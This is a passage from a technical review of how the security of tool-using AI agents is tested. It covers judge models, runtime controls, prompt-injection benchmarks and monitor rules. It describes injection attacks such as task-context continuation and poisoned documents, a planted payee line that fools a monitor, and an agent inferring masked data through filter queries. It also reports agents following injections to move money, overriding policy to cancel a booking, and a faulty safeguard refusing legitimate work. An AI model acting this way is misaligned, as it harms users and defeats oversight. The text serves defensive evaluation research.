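Many teams evaluate agents by having a language model read the transcript and judge whether the agent did well. *When Evaluators of AI Agents Disagree* (Im, 2026) tests this practice on tau2-bench, a benchmark in which an agent serves simulated airline and retail customers and can change a database. The study used real models as agents and did not involve Liu's runtimes, so it is independent evidence about how to score a test.

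In one episode, a customer asks to cancel a reservation that the airline's policy does not allow the agent to cancel. The agent cancels it anyway, and the conversation ends politely. The judge model passes the episode, but the benchmark's own scoring fails it because the final database differs from the correct one.

Im scored 2,160 episodes with both the benchmark's scoring and a judge, GPT-4.1 mini. When given the same episode twice, the judge returned the same verdict 98.2 per cent of the time. But it agreed with the benchmark in only 56.2 per cent of episodes, and it passed 929 of the 1,007 that the benchmark failed. Taking a majority vote over repeated judgements would not have helped, because the judge made the same errors each time.

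To find out which verdicts were right, two people labeled 120 of the episodes without seeing any evaluator's answer. They confirmed 11 in which the agent made a change it should not have made. Im compared several judges on these 120 episodes with a simple rule that uses no model. The rule checks whether the task called for a database change and whether one occurred, and compares the two. The judges in the table read complete transcripts.

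| Evaluator | Forbidden changes passed (of 11) | Fully correct episodes failed (of 55) |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4.1 mini | 10 | 1 |
| GPT-4.1 mini, given the policy | 11 | 0 |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 6 | 11 |
| GPT-5.6 Sol, given the policy | 0 | 40 |
| Simple rule about changes | 0 | 2 |
| Comparison with the correct database | 0 | 9 |

The stronger judge caught more forbidden changes, but when it also had the policy document, it rejected most of the episodes that the annotators considered correct. A transcript seems to be a poor basis for judging an episode, at least for the judges Im tried, which all came from one provider.

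Im's criteria for the 11 episodes almost guaranteed the simple rule a perfect score. An episode counted if the annotators rejected the agent's decision and an unexpected change had occurred, and the rule flags exactly such changes. The number of these episodes that the judges passed is more informative.

The annotators found 53 episodes in which the agent's decision about changing the database was wrong, and the rule caught only 24 of them. In 25 of the 29 it missed, the task did call for a change, but the agent changed the wrong thing or acted at the wrong time. An observer in a runtime test therefore has to record which file the agent deleted and who received the message, not just that a deletion or a message occurred.

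The human labels have weaknesses too. Im and one colleague assigned them. They initially agreed on three quarters of the decisions about changes, and had to settle at least one label in 62 of the 120 episodes. There were only 11 forbidden changes, so the differences between judges are imprecise. Im's main comparisons held up when the analysis used only the labels on which the two had initially agreed.

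#### A check that refused legitimate work

Im also tested safeguards that reviewed each change before it reached the database, using a language model to decide whether the evidence supported it. Without safeguards, 11.1 per cent of episodes contained a forbidden change, and the safeguards produced no statistically significant reduction in that rate.

In one retail episode, the reviewing model rejected a legitimate change to an order five times because it could not confirm the order's status. The status was at character 950 of the tool result, but the safeguard had cut the result off after 800. The safeguard then ended the episode without making the change. The benchmark scored the episode as a failure, but the judge read another polite conversation and passed it.

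This was an ordinary programming fault in a security check. A test suite made up only of attacks would have missed it, because the safeguard would have appeared to be strict. A scripted legitimate workflow with a long tool result would have found it on the first run.

### Removing one check at a time

Liu identified which checks were responsible for HCP's results by testing 16 copies of it, each with one check removed or weakened. Software engineers call this mutation testing and use it to measure whether a test suite detects deliberate faults.

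The June version relied mainly on a counterfactual calculation, which worked out from the recorded outcomes which attacks a missing component would have let through. Running an altered copy is better evidence, because another check may turn out to stop the attack after all. These are some of the results:

| Check removed or weakened in HCP | Attacks that then succeeded (of 18) | What else revealed the fault |
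|---|---|---|
| Grant matching | 6 | |
| Owner of a handle | 2 | |
| Principal named in an approval | 1 | |
| One-time use of an approval | 1 | |
| Data label on a transfer | 1 | |
| Integrity code, request digest or expiry of an approval (three separate removals) | 0 each | A separate test of each |
| Priority of the adapter's answer over the caller's hint | 0 | A test with a conflicting hint, which led to an unauthorized read |
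| Record of refusals | 0 | The missing evidence |

It would be a mistake to conclude that the checks in the last three rows are useless. Let S(a) be the set of checks that would each stop attack a on their own. Removing check c lets the attack through only if

S(a) = {c}

This condition can fail either because c was never relevant to the attack or because another check also stops it. If removing a check lets no attack succeed, that shows only that none of these 18 attacks depended on that check alone. Logging is a separate case because it was never meant to stop attacks.

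The positive counts need the same caution because they partly reflect how many attacks Liu wrote for each check. Six attacks depended on grant matching and one on the label check, but adding ten attacks that copied salary data to forbidden destinations would give the label check the largest count in the table.

#### Targeted witnesses

For a check whose removal opened no attack, Liu wrote a targeted witness. This is a test in which the check in question is the only thing that stands between the call and the forbidden effect, so that S(a) contains just that check. For the request digest, which ties an approval to the call it answered, a witness could work like this:

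1. The tester gives the caller grants to delete both the draft files and the contracts.
2. The caller requests the deletion of the drafts, and the simulated user approves it.
3. The caller attaches that approval to a request to delete the contracts.
4. The intact runtime should refuse, because the digest doesn't match, and the contracts should remain.
5. The altered copy, which doesn't compare digests, should delete them.

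The first step is easy to get wrong. A good witness is a call that is legitimate in every respect except the one being tested. If the caller has no grant for the contracts, grant matching will stop the call in both versions and hide the missing comparison. For the same reason, the approval must be current, unused and issued to the same caller.

The contrast between steps 4 and 5 makes the test convincing. On its own, the intact runtime's refusal could have several causes, and the altered copy's deletion could mean that the test never exercised the check. Together, they show that the check works in this case and that nothing else would have prevented the deletion.

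A witness provides little evidence about other cases. For example, the digest comparison might handle file names correctly but fail to cover a payment's recipient. A witness also doesn't show that an attacker could easily create the situation in practice, because the tester has arranged everything in the attacker's favour.

Waghmare and Sufi applied the same idea to their own runtime. They disabled five safety mechanisms one at a time and ran 43 existing tests on each altered version and on the original. The tests detected all five faults. They recorded failed assertions separately from unexpected errors in the test program, which serves the same purpose as Liu's inconclusive category. They describe the five faults as a selection, so the result doesn't show their tests would detect every fault of this kind.

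They also found a fault in how their system accepted evidence. The system approves a replacement supplier only if the supplier gives the expected answer in every test case. When they tried all 160 combinations in a small set of possible records, the system accepted a record with no test cases, because a statement about every case is true when there are no cases. A tester can make the same mistake with a runtime. If the attack scripts fail to load, "no attack succeeded" is true, so the report should give the number of attacks that ran.

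### What the agreement between HCP and the comparator shows

Liu's results call for caution, most obviously because Liu wrote the attacks around the eight properties and then tested two runtimes built to enforce them. This is close to a conformance test. A correct implementation should score 0 in 18, so a failure would have been more surprising than the success.

The 18 attacks were not a random sample, so the figure also can't be used to estimate how often attacks would succeed elsewhere. Even if they had been a random sample of independent attacks, a runtime that stopped all 18 could let through up to about 15 per cent of such attacks, at the 95 per cent confidence level (1 − 0.05^(1/18) ≈ 0.15). The count also excludes any attack that exploits a property outside the list, such as a tool definition that becomes deceptive after review.

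Liu wrote both the runtime and the comparator, so the comparator is not an independent check. If Liu misunderstood an invariant, both runtimes and the tests would probably contain the same misunderstanding, and their results would agree. The runtimes shared a limit in the data-copy experiment, where both let a caller send a secret it already knew to a destination that a grant covered. Waghmare and Sufi face a similar problem, because their runtime and the careful alternative share code for contracts, authority checks and validation. They call the alternative a functional control and say explicitly that it is not an independent implementation. It also agreed with their runtime on every measured outcome.

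Liu's choice of baseline also affects how large the improvement looks. Liu meant the connection controls as a reasonable set of common measures, and acknowledges in the June version of the paper that stronger defences are possible. A team that already keeps access lists on its servers would start with fewer than 11 of the 18 attacks succeeding.

The paper is a preprint by the developer of HCP, who works at SymbolicLight Research in Foshan, China. The June version came with a public repository of code and test materials, so others can examine how the tests work. Some of the raw data behind the revised paper are unpublished, so outsiders can't check every reported number against the original records.

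The agreement still supports three narrower conclusions. The first is that the eight invariants are compatible with each other and with ordinary work, because two programs enforced all of them and completed all 25 workflows. This was not guaranteed, since strict rules can easily forbid something users need, as the ownership rule did.

It also shows, as the data-copy tests did, that the protection does not depend on HCP's particular design. An operator who already has a gateway could add grant matching, resource resolution and approval binding to the gateway and the service without adopting HCP. This result is somewhat more credible because the paper is by HCP's developer, whose interest it goes against.

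Finally, the comparison with the connection controls links the difference in outcomes to specific missing checks. The removals support this, because each changed only one check. That is better evidence than comparing two complete products, which may differ in many ways at once.

In the most useful next test, somebody else would write the attacks, preferably from the list of invariants alone and without seeing HCP's code. The same scripts could then test a runtime that a third party built for ordinary use. Any attack that succeeded would show either a fault in that runtime or an invariant that two readers understand differently.

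## Separating the runtime's control from the model's behaviour

Most published tests of agent security include the model, unlike tests that use scripted calls. The tester plants an instruction where the agent will read it, gives the agent an ordinary task, and reports the attack success rate, the share of runs in which the attacker's goal was achieved. This rate is a reasonable measure of how the whole agent performed against those attacks, but a poor measure of the runtime, because an attack can fail before the model makes any call for the runtime to refuse.

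### Four conditions for a successful attack

In the calendar example, the outsider receives the secret only if four things happen in order. The planted text has to enter the model's context, which is called exposure. The model has to make an attempt, meaning a call that would achieve the attacker's goal if the runtime executed it. The runtime has to execute that call, and the goal has to come about. The success rate is therefore a product:

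P(goal) = P(exposed) × P(attempt | exposed) × P(executed | attempt) × P(goal | executed)

The vertical bar means "given". Each event requires the one before it, so the formula does not depend on the events being independent. P(executed | attempt) accounts for the runtime's refusals. The runtime's interception rate, the share of attempts it refuses, is 1 minus this probability.

Suppose a tester runs two runtimes 200 times each. Every run exposes the model to the attack, and every executed attempt achieves the goal. These numbers are invented:

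| Runtime | Model | Runs with an attempt | Attempts executed | Attack success rate |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Permits every call | Never follows the injection | 0 | 0 | 0% |
| Refuses 19 attempts in 20 | Follows it half the time | 100 | 5 | 2.5% |

The useless runtime gets the perfect score, but if the tester swapped only the models, it would let through 50 per cent of attacks and the other runtime would let through none. In the top row, the interception rate is undefined because it is 0 divided by 0. Reporting it as 100 per cent would attribute the model's caution to the runtime.

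The factors don't divide perfectly between model and runtime. A runtime that seals reads can reduce exposure by keeping planted text out of the context. A refusal can also change what the model proposes next, and retries within a run raise the chance that one attempt gets past an imperfect check. A tester should therefore record every step and state whether a rate is per call or per run.

The runtime needs a score of its own because an operator may later change the model and lose any protection the old one provided. Some testers would object to a separate score. AMTSO's *Guidelines for Testing of Agentic Security Products* (2026), a draft from an industry body for security testing, recommends giving a product the same score wherever it places its check, provided that users end up equally protected. That is fair when comparing finished products. But the draft also concerns the *additional*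 value a product delivers, which testers must measure by comparing the same agent with and without it. If the model never attempts the attack, that comparison shows no benefit however good the product is.

### What the attack benchmarks count

Four public benchmarks treat these factors differently:

| Benchmark | Where the attack is | What the success rate mainly reflects |
|---|---|---|
| AgentDojo | In data that the agent may come across during a task | All four factors |
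| InjecAgent | In a prepared tool result that the tester gives the model | Attempts after exposure |
| MCPTox | In the description of an MCP tool, which the model has from the start | Attempts after exposure |
| MSB (MCP Security Bench) | In tool names, descriptions and results, with real tools running over MCP | All four factors |

InjecAgent and MCPTox examine the calls the model writes, so a runtime behind the model would not affect their scores. They are useful for comparing models and for finding attack wording that works. AgentDojo and MSB allow a runtime between the model and the tools, but a single success rate from either combines the model's choices with the runtime's.

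Benchmark results also go out of date as models change. In *Formal Runtime Verification for Tool-Using LLM Agents*, Kekatos, Lekidis and colleagues (2026) counted the outcomes of AgentDojo's published runs and found that attacks on OpenAI's GPT-4o with no defence succeeded in 1,931 of 6,680 runs, or 28.9 per cent. In Liu's test on the same benchmark, a newer GPT model never attempted the attacker's action. The tasks and attacks differed, so the two results don't measure progress between the models, but a runtime would have had many such actions to refuse in the first test and none in the second. The papers that introduced InjecAgent, MCPTox and MSB tested models from 2025 or earlier, so their published rates are a weak guide to current agents.

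#### Microsoft's 26.67 per cent

In April 2026, Microsoft reported a policy violation rate of 26.67 per cent for an agent whose only safeguard was safety rules in its prompt. The internal test used 45 adversarial prompts and 15 valid ones. The rate could mean 12 violations in the 45 adversarial prompts or 16 in all 60.

Microsoft explains that more than one in four adversarial scenarios succeeded, which suggests 12 of 45, but the post gives no counts to confirm the denominator. If the denominator was 60 and all 16 violations came from adversarial prompts, the rate among attacks was 16 of 45, or 36 per cent. Even if it was 12 of 45, the 95 per cent confidence interval runs from about 16 to 41 per cent, so the second decimal place of the reported rate means little.

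Microsoft published the figure to introduce its Agent Governance Toolkit, which checks tool calls against a policy. The figure describes the model without the toolkit, so it doesn't show how well the toolkit works. With either denominator, though, it supports Microsoft's narrower conclusion that prompt rules alone are not a security boundary.

### A live test that records each step

Liu tested the runtimes with live models on AgentDojo and recorded exposure, attempts, refusals and goals separately. After excluding composite tasks, Liu used a fixed pseudo-random order to select eight tasks for development and 24 for the test. Two models, gpt-6.1-sol and deepseek-v4-pro, worked on the test tasks under direct execution (which runs every call), the gateway comparator and HCP. Both controllers had the same grants, which permitted every read, plus the write operations and target fields in the task's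 reference solution.

On the development tasks, Liu compared four kinds of attack and kept the two that achieved most without controls:

- Task-context continuation presents the attacker's goal as an unfinished step that the user's task requires.
- Source-document substitution replaces a record that the agent relies on, such as a bill, with the attacker's version. Liu regards this as poisoned data, because it need not contain an instruction.

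Liu fixed the rule for choosing them in advance, and froze the tasks, attacks and code before the first test request. The scorer identified attempts by applying the model's call to an isolated copy of the environment and running AgentDojo's own attack check there, so it could detect an attempt even when the runtime had refused the call.

| Model and attack | Runtime | Sessions run | Sessions with an attempt | Attacker goals achieved |
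|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT, both attacks | All three | 144 | 0 | 0 |
| DeepSeek, source-document substitution | All three | 46 | 0 | 0 |
| DeepSeek, task-context continuation | Direct execution | 17 | 4 | 4 |
| DeepSeek, task-context continuation | Gateway comparator | 16 | 4 | 0 |
| DeepSeek, task-context continuation | HCP | 13 | 1 | 0 |

The attack text reached GPT in 141 of its 144 sessions, so P(exposed) was about 98 per cent. P(attempt | exposed) was zero in this sample, so GPT's sessions give no information about interception. Direct execution, which has no controls, scored as well as HCP.

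DeepSeek followed some of the injections. Under direct execution, it transferred money to the attacker, posted a secret to a web page, removed a user from a workspace and sent a colleague a phishing link. Under the gateway comparator, it made seven calls aimed at an attacker's operation, across four sessions, and the comparator refused all seven. Under HCP, it made three, all in one session, and HCP refused all three.

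Comparing success rates alone would overstate HCP's effect. DeepSeek achieved the attacker's goal in 4 of 17 sessions under direct execution (24 per cent) and in none of 13 under HCP, but it made an attempt in only one of those 13. Under a runtime that permitted everything, the attack would presumably have succeeded in 1 of those 13 sessions (8 per cent). Most of the apparent improvement therefore came from fewer attempts, probably by chance or because different tasks ran to completion. Only 128 of DeepSeek's 216 planned sessions ran, and 20 of those ended inconclusively.

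Source-document substitution caused most of the attack effects during development, mainly on one bill-payment task and one article summary, but it caused none on the new tasks in the test. The test therefore gives no evidence about how either controller handles poisoned data.

#### How much 7 of 7 and 3 of 3 establish

The 95 per cent bound worked out earlier for the 18 scripted attacks becomes, for n refusals in n attempts,

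1 − 0.05^(1/n)

The result depends on whether n counts calls or sessions:

| Runtime | Refusals counted by | n | Share that could still get through |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gateway comparator | Call | 7 | 35% |
| Gateway comparator | Session | 4 | 53% |
| HCP | Call | 3 | 63% |
| HCP | Session | 1 | 95% |

Sessions are probably the better unit, since several calls in one session usually pursue the same goal. Counted by session, the live test provides almost no evidence about HCP's interception rate. A tester would need 59 independent attempts with no failure to bring the upper bound on the failure rate below 5 per cent, and 299 to bring it below 1 per cent. Liu also compared attack goals task by task and found no statistically significant difference between either controller and direct execution, because outcomes changed on only three tasks.

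This calculation treats the runtime as a black box, but both controllers apply a fixed rule, so the same call in the same state should always get the same answer. Liu checked all 1,012 calls that the models made under the two controllers and found no decision that departed from the grants. Together with the scripted attacks, this is better evidence that the controllers work than the ten refusals are. However, the 1,012 calls include reads, which the grants always allowed.

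#### An attacker with a second try

A fixed attack gives the attacker only one chance, so Liu ran a follow-up in which the attacker could revise the text. It used 24 new tasks and three other models, gemini-3.6-flash-high, deepseek-flash and GLM-5.3-flash:

1. A program writes a task-context continuation from the attacker's goal and the task's reference calls, and places it in a field that an attacker could control.
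2. The agent works on the task. If the attack succeeds, the test of that combination ends.
3. If it fails, deepseek-flash reads the transcript and writes one revised attack.
4. The agent starts the task again with the revised text.

The experiment had 216 cells, each a combination of a task, a model and a runtime. Seven were inconclusive because they reached a limit on turns or tool calls. In the other 209, no model attempted the attacker's goal under any runtime, including direct execution, even though the attack text reached the model in 211 of 212 scored first-round sessions.

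Liu gives a 95 per cent upper bound of 1.8 per cent for the attacks' success rate. This bound applies to the whole product. The attacks also failed without controls, so the low rate is due to the models. Liu therefore states that the follow-up does not estimate how well the controllers prevent attempts.

The 1.8 per cent is also optimistic, because the formula assumes that the 209 cells are independent, but they share 24 tasks. The same formula gives 5.1 per cent for the 71 decisive cells under direct execution, and 13.8 per cent if each task counts once. The attacker was also fairly weak, with only one revision, written by a small model that was also under test. A persistent human attacker could try many more times, as the players in Uchibeke's banking contest did.

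### Replaying recorded runs

Testers can get more attempts by reusing those that models have already made. Kekatos and colleagues fed AgentDojo's recorded runs to a monitor, without running a model, and checked whether it would have raised an alarm. Each of the 1,931 successful attacks on GPT-4o then becomes a test case in which exposure, attempt, execution and goal have already occurred, and only the monitor's response is left to test.

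They wrote their rules in metric first-order temporal logic, a formal language for conditions on sequences of events. It can refer to particular objects, such as a payee, and to the time between events. The rule for destructive actions is

□ ∀a. (destructive(a) → ◆ approved(a))

where □ means "at every point" and ◆ means "at some earlier point". In words, an action that destroys something requires an earlier approval for it. Four similar rules cover switching off protections, making payments, sending data outside and controlling devices. An existing program called MonPoly can evaluate such rules on a log of events.

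On the GPT-4o runs, the five rules flagged 1,354 of the 1,931 successful attacks (70.1 per cent) and 36 of the 123 harmless runs (29.3 per cent). Kekatos and colleagues consider these rates suitable for choosing runs for human review, but not for blocking calls. The rules flagged 52.4 per cent of the successful attacks before the final harmful call, and another 17.7 per cent only at that call.

#### Why approvals were missing

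The rules were meant to depend on earlier approvals, but none of AgentDojo's 6,899 GPT-4o runs contains a record of one. The monitor therefore treated every payment as unapproved and in effect flagged certain types of action. On the banking tasks it caught 97.4 per cent of successful attacks but also flagged 79.2 per cent of harmless runs, because those tasks are about paying people.

An AgentDojo run contains only one user message, at the start. The user never has a chance to approve a proposed action, so better logging would not have helped. In τ-bench, the predecessor of the customer service benchmark in Im's study, the user gave explicit permission before the agent changed anything in 52.5 per cent of the 1,980 recorded runs. But τ-bench contains no attacks, so it cannot be used to measure a detection rate. Kekatos and colleagues suggest combining conversations like those in τ-bench with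 AgentDojo's attack labels.

#### Rules that use the history

When the recordings contain useful history, rules that refer to it are more precise. One rule flags a payment only if the payee has not appeared as a sender or recipient in earlier account data. Compared with flagging every payment, this rule reduced alarms on harmless banking runs from 44 to 24 per cent, but detection also fell from 79.2 to 70.0 per cent.

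An attacker can exploit this rule by planting the new payee in the history. Kekatos and colleagues inserted a single line, formatted like an account record, into each run that the rule had flagged. In 94 per cent of those runs, the rule then accepted the attacker's account as a known payee. This is the problem of evidence and authority again, because the rule let text approve a recipient based on its format. They changed the rule to accept a payee only from the response to a lookup that the agent had actually made. The planted line then never worked, and detection and false alarms stayed the same. The corrected rule would still fail if the attacker controlled the tool that answers the lookup.

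The weak and corrected rules gave identical results on recordings without the planted line. So even a benchmark that contains every field a rule needs may not reveal that the rule is unsafe unless someone attacks the rule itself.

#### A schema for recordings

Kekatos and colleagues propose that benchmarks record twelve fields for each event:

| Purpose | Fields |
|---|---|
| When and by whom | `timestamp`, `actor`, `session_id` |
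| What happened | `tool`, `action`, `object`, `recipient` |
| Where the information came from | `source`, `trust_domain` |
| Whether anyone approved it | `approval_id` |
| What changed | `state_before`, `state_after` |

AgentDojo and the other two attack collections in the study record the tool and action, and some of the objects and recipients. They lack real timestamps, session identifiers, trust domains and structured records of state, and contain almost no approvals. The software that runs a benchmark has this information when it calls a tool, so recording it would take little work.

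The schema is designed for replaying policies, and its twelve fields lack two things needed to measure a runtime's control. They don't record whether planted text reached the model, so a tester can't calculate P(attempt | exposed). They also don't record whether the runtime refused a call and why, so a tester can't distinguish a refused call from one that ran and changed nothing. HCP's refusal records would supply that information.

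#### What would have happened next

A recorded run does not show how the agent would have responded if a monitor had refused one of its calls. If the monitor would have stopped the third call, the agent might not have made the recorded fourth call, which it made after the third had run. Kekatos and colleagues leave how agents adapt to enforcement for future work.

Liu deals with this by drawing only limited conclusions from the replay. To find out what the controllers' refusals had prevented, Liu ran each of the 241 writes refused in both live studies separately, on a copy of the environment as it stood before the call. Five of them achieved an attacker's goal. Most of the others departed from the model solution but served no attacker. In a second version, Liu replayed each session up to the first refused call, executed that call, and stopped there because the rest of the recording no longer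 applied. This achieved four attacker goals. These results confirm that some of the refusals prevented real harm, but don't show what the model would have done after a different decision.

### Conformance and benchmark results

A live test can give good results despite a fault in the control if the models never trigger it. *If Agents Were Angels, No Governance Would Be Necessary* (Millstone, Akidau and colleagues, 2026) therefore separates conformance testing from benchmarking. Conformance tests check whether the code does what its specification requires. The benchmark measures what agents then receive and do, and how much useful work they complete. It starts only after the code has passed its conformance tests, and a good benchmark result cannot make up for a failed conformance test.

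The system sits between the agent and its tools and checks both calls and responses. It can refuse a call, hold it for approval or narrow a query, and it can remove records, fields or secrets from the response before the model sees them. The data owner sets the maximum permission, and a second policy for each agent can only reduce it.

The conformance tests cover 25 requirements in 352 combinations of conditions. For example, they check that the order of the rules makes no difference and that an agent's policy cannot widen the owner's. Millstone and colleagues also introduced deliberate faults, as Liu did with HCP. The tests caught all 23 faults that changed the system's behaviour, and the other two did not change it in the combinations tested.

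The benchmark has 71 tasks on simulated versions of Jira and ServiceNow, which companies use to track software issues and service requests. The 3,621 trials covered four models from Anthropic and OpenAI, and the table's percentages are pooled over all four. "Prompt rules" means six written instructions about handling data, and "boundary" means the system under test.

| Outcome | No rules | Prompt rules | Prompt rules and boundary |
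|---|---|---|---|
| Protected data entered the model's context | 55.1% | 52.1% | 0.0% |
| The answer contained an exact protected value | 27.5% | 3.7% | 0.2% |
| A forbidden change took effect | 8.1% | 5.5% | 0.0% |
| At least one of these | 63.3% | 57.6% | 0.2% |
| The agent fulfilled the request, according to a model judge | 83.2% | 79.1% | 60.9% |

Recording the outcomes separately shows that the prompt rules made the models reveal much less in their answers but hardly affected what the models had already read or changed. Measuring only the final answers would have made the rules look very effective.

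The fall from 57.6 to 0.2 per cent overstates the typical effect, because some scenarios contributed more trials than others. When Millstone and colleagues gave each scenario equal weight, the reduction was 41.2 percentage points, with a 95 per cent interval from 27.7 to 54.9. For individual models, the reduction ranged from 32.4 to 49.3 points. The boundary was the same for every model, so differences in the models' behaviour probably explain at least part of that range.

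The boundary had to intervene far more often in these trials than the controllers did in Liu's, partly because these trials also count protected data entering the context, which can happen through an ordinary read without any attacker persuading the model. The rate of forbidden changes, 5.5 per cent with prompt rules, is closer to what Liu counted. The tasks were also chosen so that policy would matter. In 66 of the 71, the specification called for the boundary to refuse, hold or alter something, so the fall in fulfilled requests doesn't predict the effect on everyday work. The developers work for Redpanda, which has a production version of the system.

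#### A fault that the totals would have hidden

In 116 trials of the main comparison, the simulated backend mishandled queries that combined the agent's filter with the policy's. In 65 of those trials, it applied a broader filter than it should have. Excluding all 116 trials changes the reduction only slightly, from 41.2 points to 40.5.

It did violate one of the conditions for the system's guarantees, which is that the backend must apply both filters or the call must fail. Millstone and colleagues therefore do not claim conformance for that path. A benchmark score alone would have shown a failure rate of 0.2 per cent and suggested that everything worked.

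#### Ways around a correct control

The live trials also revealed problems that the conformance tests did not. In four trials with the boundary in place, the agent's answer contained a protected email address that the agent had never received. It had worked out the address from a person's name and the company's usual format.

In another trial, the agent could not see a masked email field but could still filter by it. It asked for records whose address contained "@partner", then "yara", then "singh", and reported how many matched each time. The counts revealed much of what the mask was meant to hide. Every step conformed to the specification, which guarantees only that the masked value is absent from the response. A scripted test would have included this sequence only if its author had thought of it.

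### Scripts, live models and recordings compared

| | Scripted calls | Live model | Replay |
|---|---|---|---|
| Source of the calls | The tester | The model under test | A model in an earlier run, often without the control |
| How often a model attempts the attack | Not measured | Measured for the chosen models and attacks | Known only for the recorded models |
| Whether the runtime refuses an attempt | Testable for any call the tester can write | Testable only if the model makes attempts | Testable if the recording contains the facts the check needs |
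| What the agent does after a refusal | Only what the tester scripted | Observable | Not observable |
| Most likely error | The tester overlooks a kind of attack | A cautious model makes the runtime look good | Missing facts make the check look better or worse than it is |

An agent's behaviour after a refusal matters because it can still try other actions. If the runtime refuses `send_message`, the model may give up, try again, ask the user for a broader grant or write a script that contacts the mail server. Explaining the refusal made agents far more likely to comply in ActPlane's tests, but it also shows a model under an attacker's influence which condition to get around. Under HCP, DeepSeek made three attacker-directed calls in one session, which suggests that a model may persist, although one session is not enough to establish a pattern.

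Millstone and colleagues tested persistent attacks more thoroughly. On 20 tasks, another model played the attacker and could change its request after every reply, for up to 15 turns. At least one failure occurred in 173 of 231 completed runs (74.9 per cent) with prompt rules alone, and in 2 of 227 (0.9 per cent) with the boundary added. The attacker received no information about the policy and did not probe the boundary's code directly, so an attacker who had studied the system might do better.

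A tester can also combine the three methods. Each workaround that a live model finds can become a script to run against every later version of the runtime. If a model rarely attempts the attacker's call, the tester could still study how it responds to a refusal by inserting the call into a live session as if the model had proposed it, letting the runtime refuse it, and then letting the model continue. This sets P(attempt | exposed) to 1. The model's response may not be typical, though, because nothing has persuaded it to pursue the attacker's goal.

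### Unauthorized effects that remain possible

All the rates so far depend on somebody or something making a call. Zhou and Zhang propose that benchmarks also measure the unauthorized effects that the controls would still allow, whether or not an agent ever produces them. In the notation of their condition on policies, this is the set

U = α(E(M(P))) \ ⟦P⟧

that is, every effect the implementation allows, minus those the policy permits. The condition holds exactly when U is empty.

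Suppose a user permits an agent to send a summary to Alice, but the agent's mail credential works for all 50 contacts in the address book. In 200 test runs the agent writes only to Alice, so the attack success rate is zero. But U contains 49 unauthorized effects, one for each of the other contacts. If the operator limits the credential to the 20 contacts inside the company, including Alice, 19 remain. If a check allows only Alice as the recipient, none remain. The attack success rate is zero in all three cases, so it does not reflect either improvement.

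A benchmark could measure this by pairing each task with an explicit grant and independent rules stating which effects are permitted. The rules would not prescribe a sequence of calls, so an agent could complete the task in a way the tester had not expected. The tester would then try calls outside the grant in a disposable environment and count those that took effect. Zhou and Zhang also want such tests to include timeouts, revoked permissions and simultaneous retries, because a successful run usually avoids the conditions in which these controls fail. They recommend separate counts for refused violations, executed violations and wrongly refused plans.

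This measure is a proposal, and its count would depend on how the tester describes the effects. The 49 effects would become one if the tester described them as "sending to anyone else". The count also doesn't reflect importance, since one way to reach an outsider may matter more than a dozen ways to reach colleagues. A tester can list recipients but not every possible text, so they would have to sample message content or group it into broad categories. They may not be able to see effects inside a remote service at all. The measure is most useful for comparing two configurations of the same system, where the tester can keep the list of effects fixed and see which ones a change removes.

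## What enforcement costs

A runtime can stop every attack by refusing everything, so an evaluation should separately measure the legitimate work it prevents. The number of refusals is a poor measure because an agent may recover from a refused call and finish the task another way, or repeat the call five times and add five refusals to the total. A task may also fail for reasons unrelated to the control. Liu uses the term "false rejection" only for a legitimate task that a policy rejected, and counts timeouts and workflows still waiting for input separately.

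By that measure, HCP and the gateway comparator rejected none of the 25 scripted workflows. Filters that react to wording did worse. When the connection controls blocked suspicious tool descriptions instead of only warning about them, successful attacks fell from 11 to 9 of 18, but completed workflows fell from 24 to 23. Blocking suspicious content stopped the same number of attacks and reduced completed workflows to 22. Such filters can reject an ordinary discussion of security or a message with contact details. Declining every approval or applying a session budget also blocks legitimate work.

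The grants were written to fit the scripted workflows. A live agent chooses its own arguments, so its calls may not match a grant even without an attack.

### Grants built from a model solution

AgentDojo's tasks come without grants, so Liu derived grants from the benchmark's own solutions. These reference-derived grants allow a write only if its target fields match those in the task's solution, which is just one way to complete the task.

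Suppose a user asks an agent to schedule lunch with Mara on Friday, and the reference solution creates an event called "Lunch with Mara". If the grant allows only that title, an agent that writes "Lunch (Mara)" is refused, although the user would probably accept either. These grants always allow at least one way to complete the task, which an administrator's grant might not, but they allow little else.

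In the first live study, which used GPT and DeepSeek, the controllers refused 40 calls that were not aimed at an attacker's goal. These calls occurred in 26 sessions and differed from the reference solution as follows:

| Difference | Refused calls |
|---|---|
| Date or time | 15 |
| Channel name | 10 |
| Title | 8 |
| City with its postal code | 5 |
| A tool that the reference solution does not use | 2 |

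In 13 sessions, nine of them with GPT, the user's task failed under a controller but succeeded in the matching session without controls. The refusals may not have caused all 13 failures, because a model can behave differently on each attempt. On the 24 tasks without an attack, GPT completed 19 under direct execution, 16 under the comparator and 17 under HCP. The two controllers had identical grants, but their results differed on three tasks. The comparator and direct execution also differed on three tasks, all of which only direct execution completed. With so few differences, neither controller's drop from direct execution was statistically significant.

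The figure of 13 probably covers only sessions that contained a refusal. Counting sessions with and without attacks, GPT completed 54 of 72 under direct execution, 49 under the comparator and 48 under HCP. The net loss relative to direct execution is five sessions under the comparator and six under HCP, or 11 in total, compared with the nine Liu reports for GPT.

### Completed tasks in the follow-up

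The follow-up tested three other models on 24 new tasks and gives a clearer estimate. Each model also attempted every task without planted text, and AgentDojo's own check determined whether it succeeded.

| | Direct execution | Gateway comparator | HCP |
|---|---|---|---|
| Clean tasks completed | 68 of 69 (98.6%) | 60 of 68 (88.2%) | 59 of 67 (88.1%) |
| Writes outside the grant in clean sessions | 13, all executed | 24, all refused | 18, all refused |

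The controls therefore reduced completion by about ten percentage points. These figures exclude 12 sessions that reached a limit on turns or tool calls: three under direct execution, four under the comparator and five under HCP. Counting those sessions as failures would give rates of 94.4, 83.3 and 81.9 per cent respectively, so the loss would be slightly larger. The controls had no observable benefit here because no model in this study attempted an attacker's goal.

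The agents also proposed more writes outside the grant when a controller was refusing such writes, probably because an agent moves on after a successful write but tries again with a different value after a refusal. The 24 refusals therefore probably represent fewer than 24 separate pieces of work.

### Replaying the refused writes

If most refusals concerned trivial differences, such as "Friday 9 October" instead of "2026-10-09", a more tolerant comparison would recover the lost work. Liu tested this offline with recorded sessions from both studies, which contained 3,299 calls that could be evaluated and 241 refused writes. A program compared each refused write with the reference solution's calls to the same tool:

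| Result | Meaning | Refused writes |
|---|---|---|
| Different in substance | Every such reference call differed in something that matters, such as the date or the object | 219 |
| No counterpart | The reference solution never used that tool | 15 |
| Unresolved | The program could not establish whether the difference mattered | 6 |
| Equivalent | The difference had no effect | 1 |

The one equivalent write differed only in an email field that the tool never reads.

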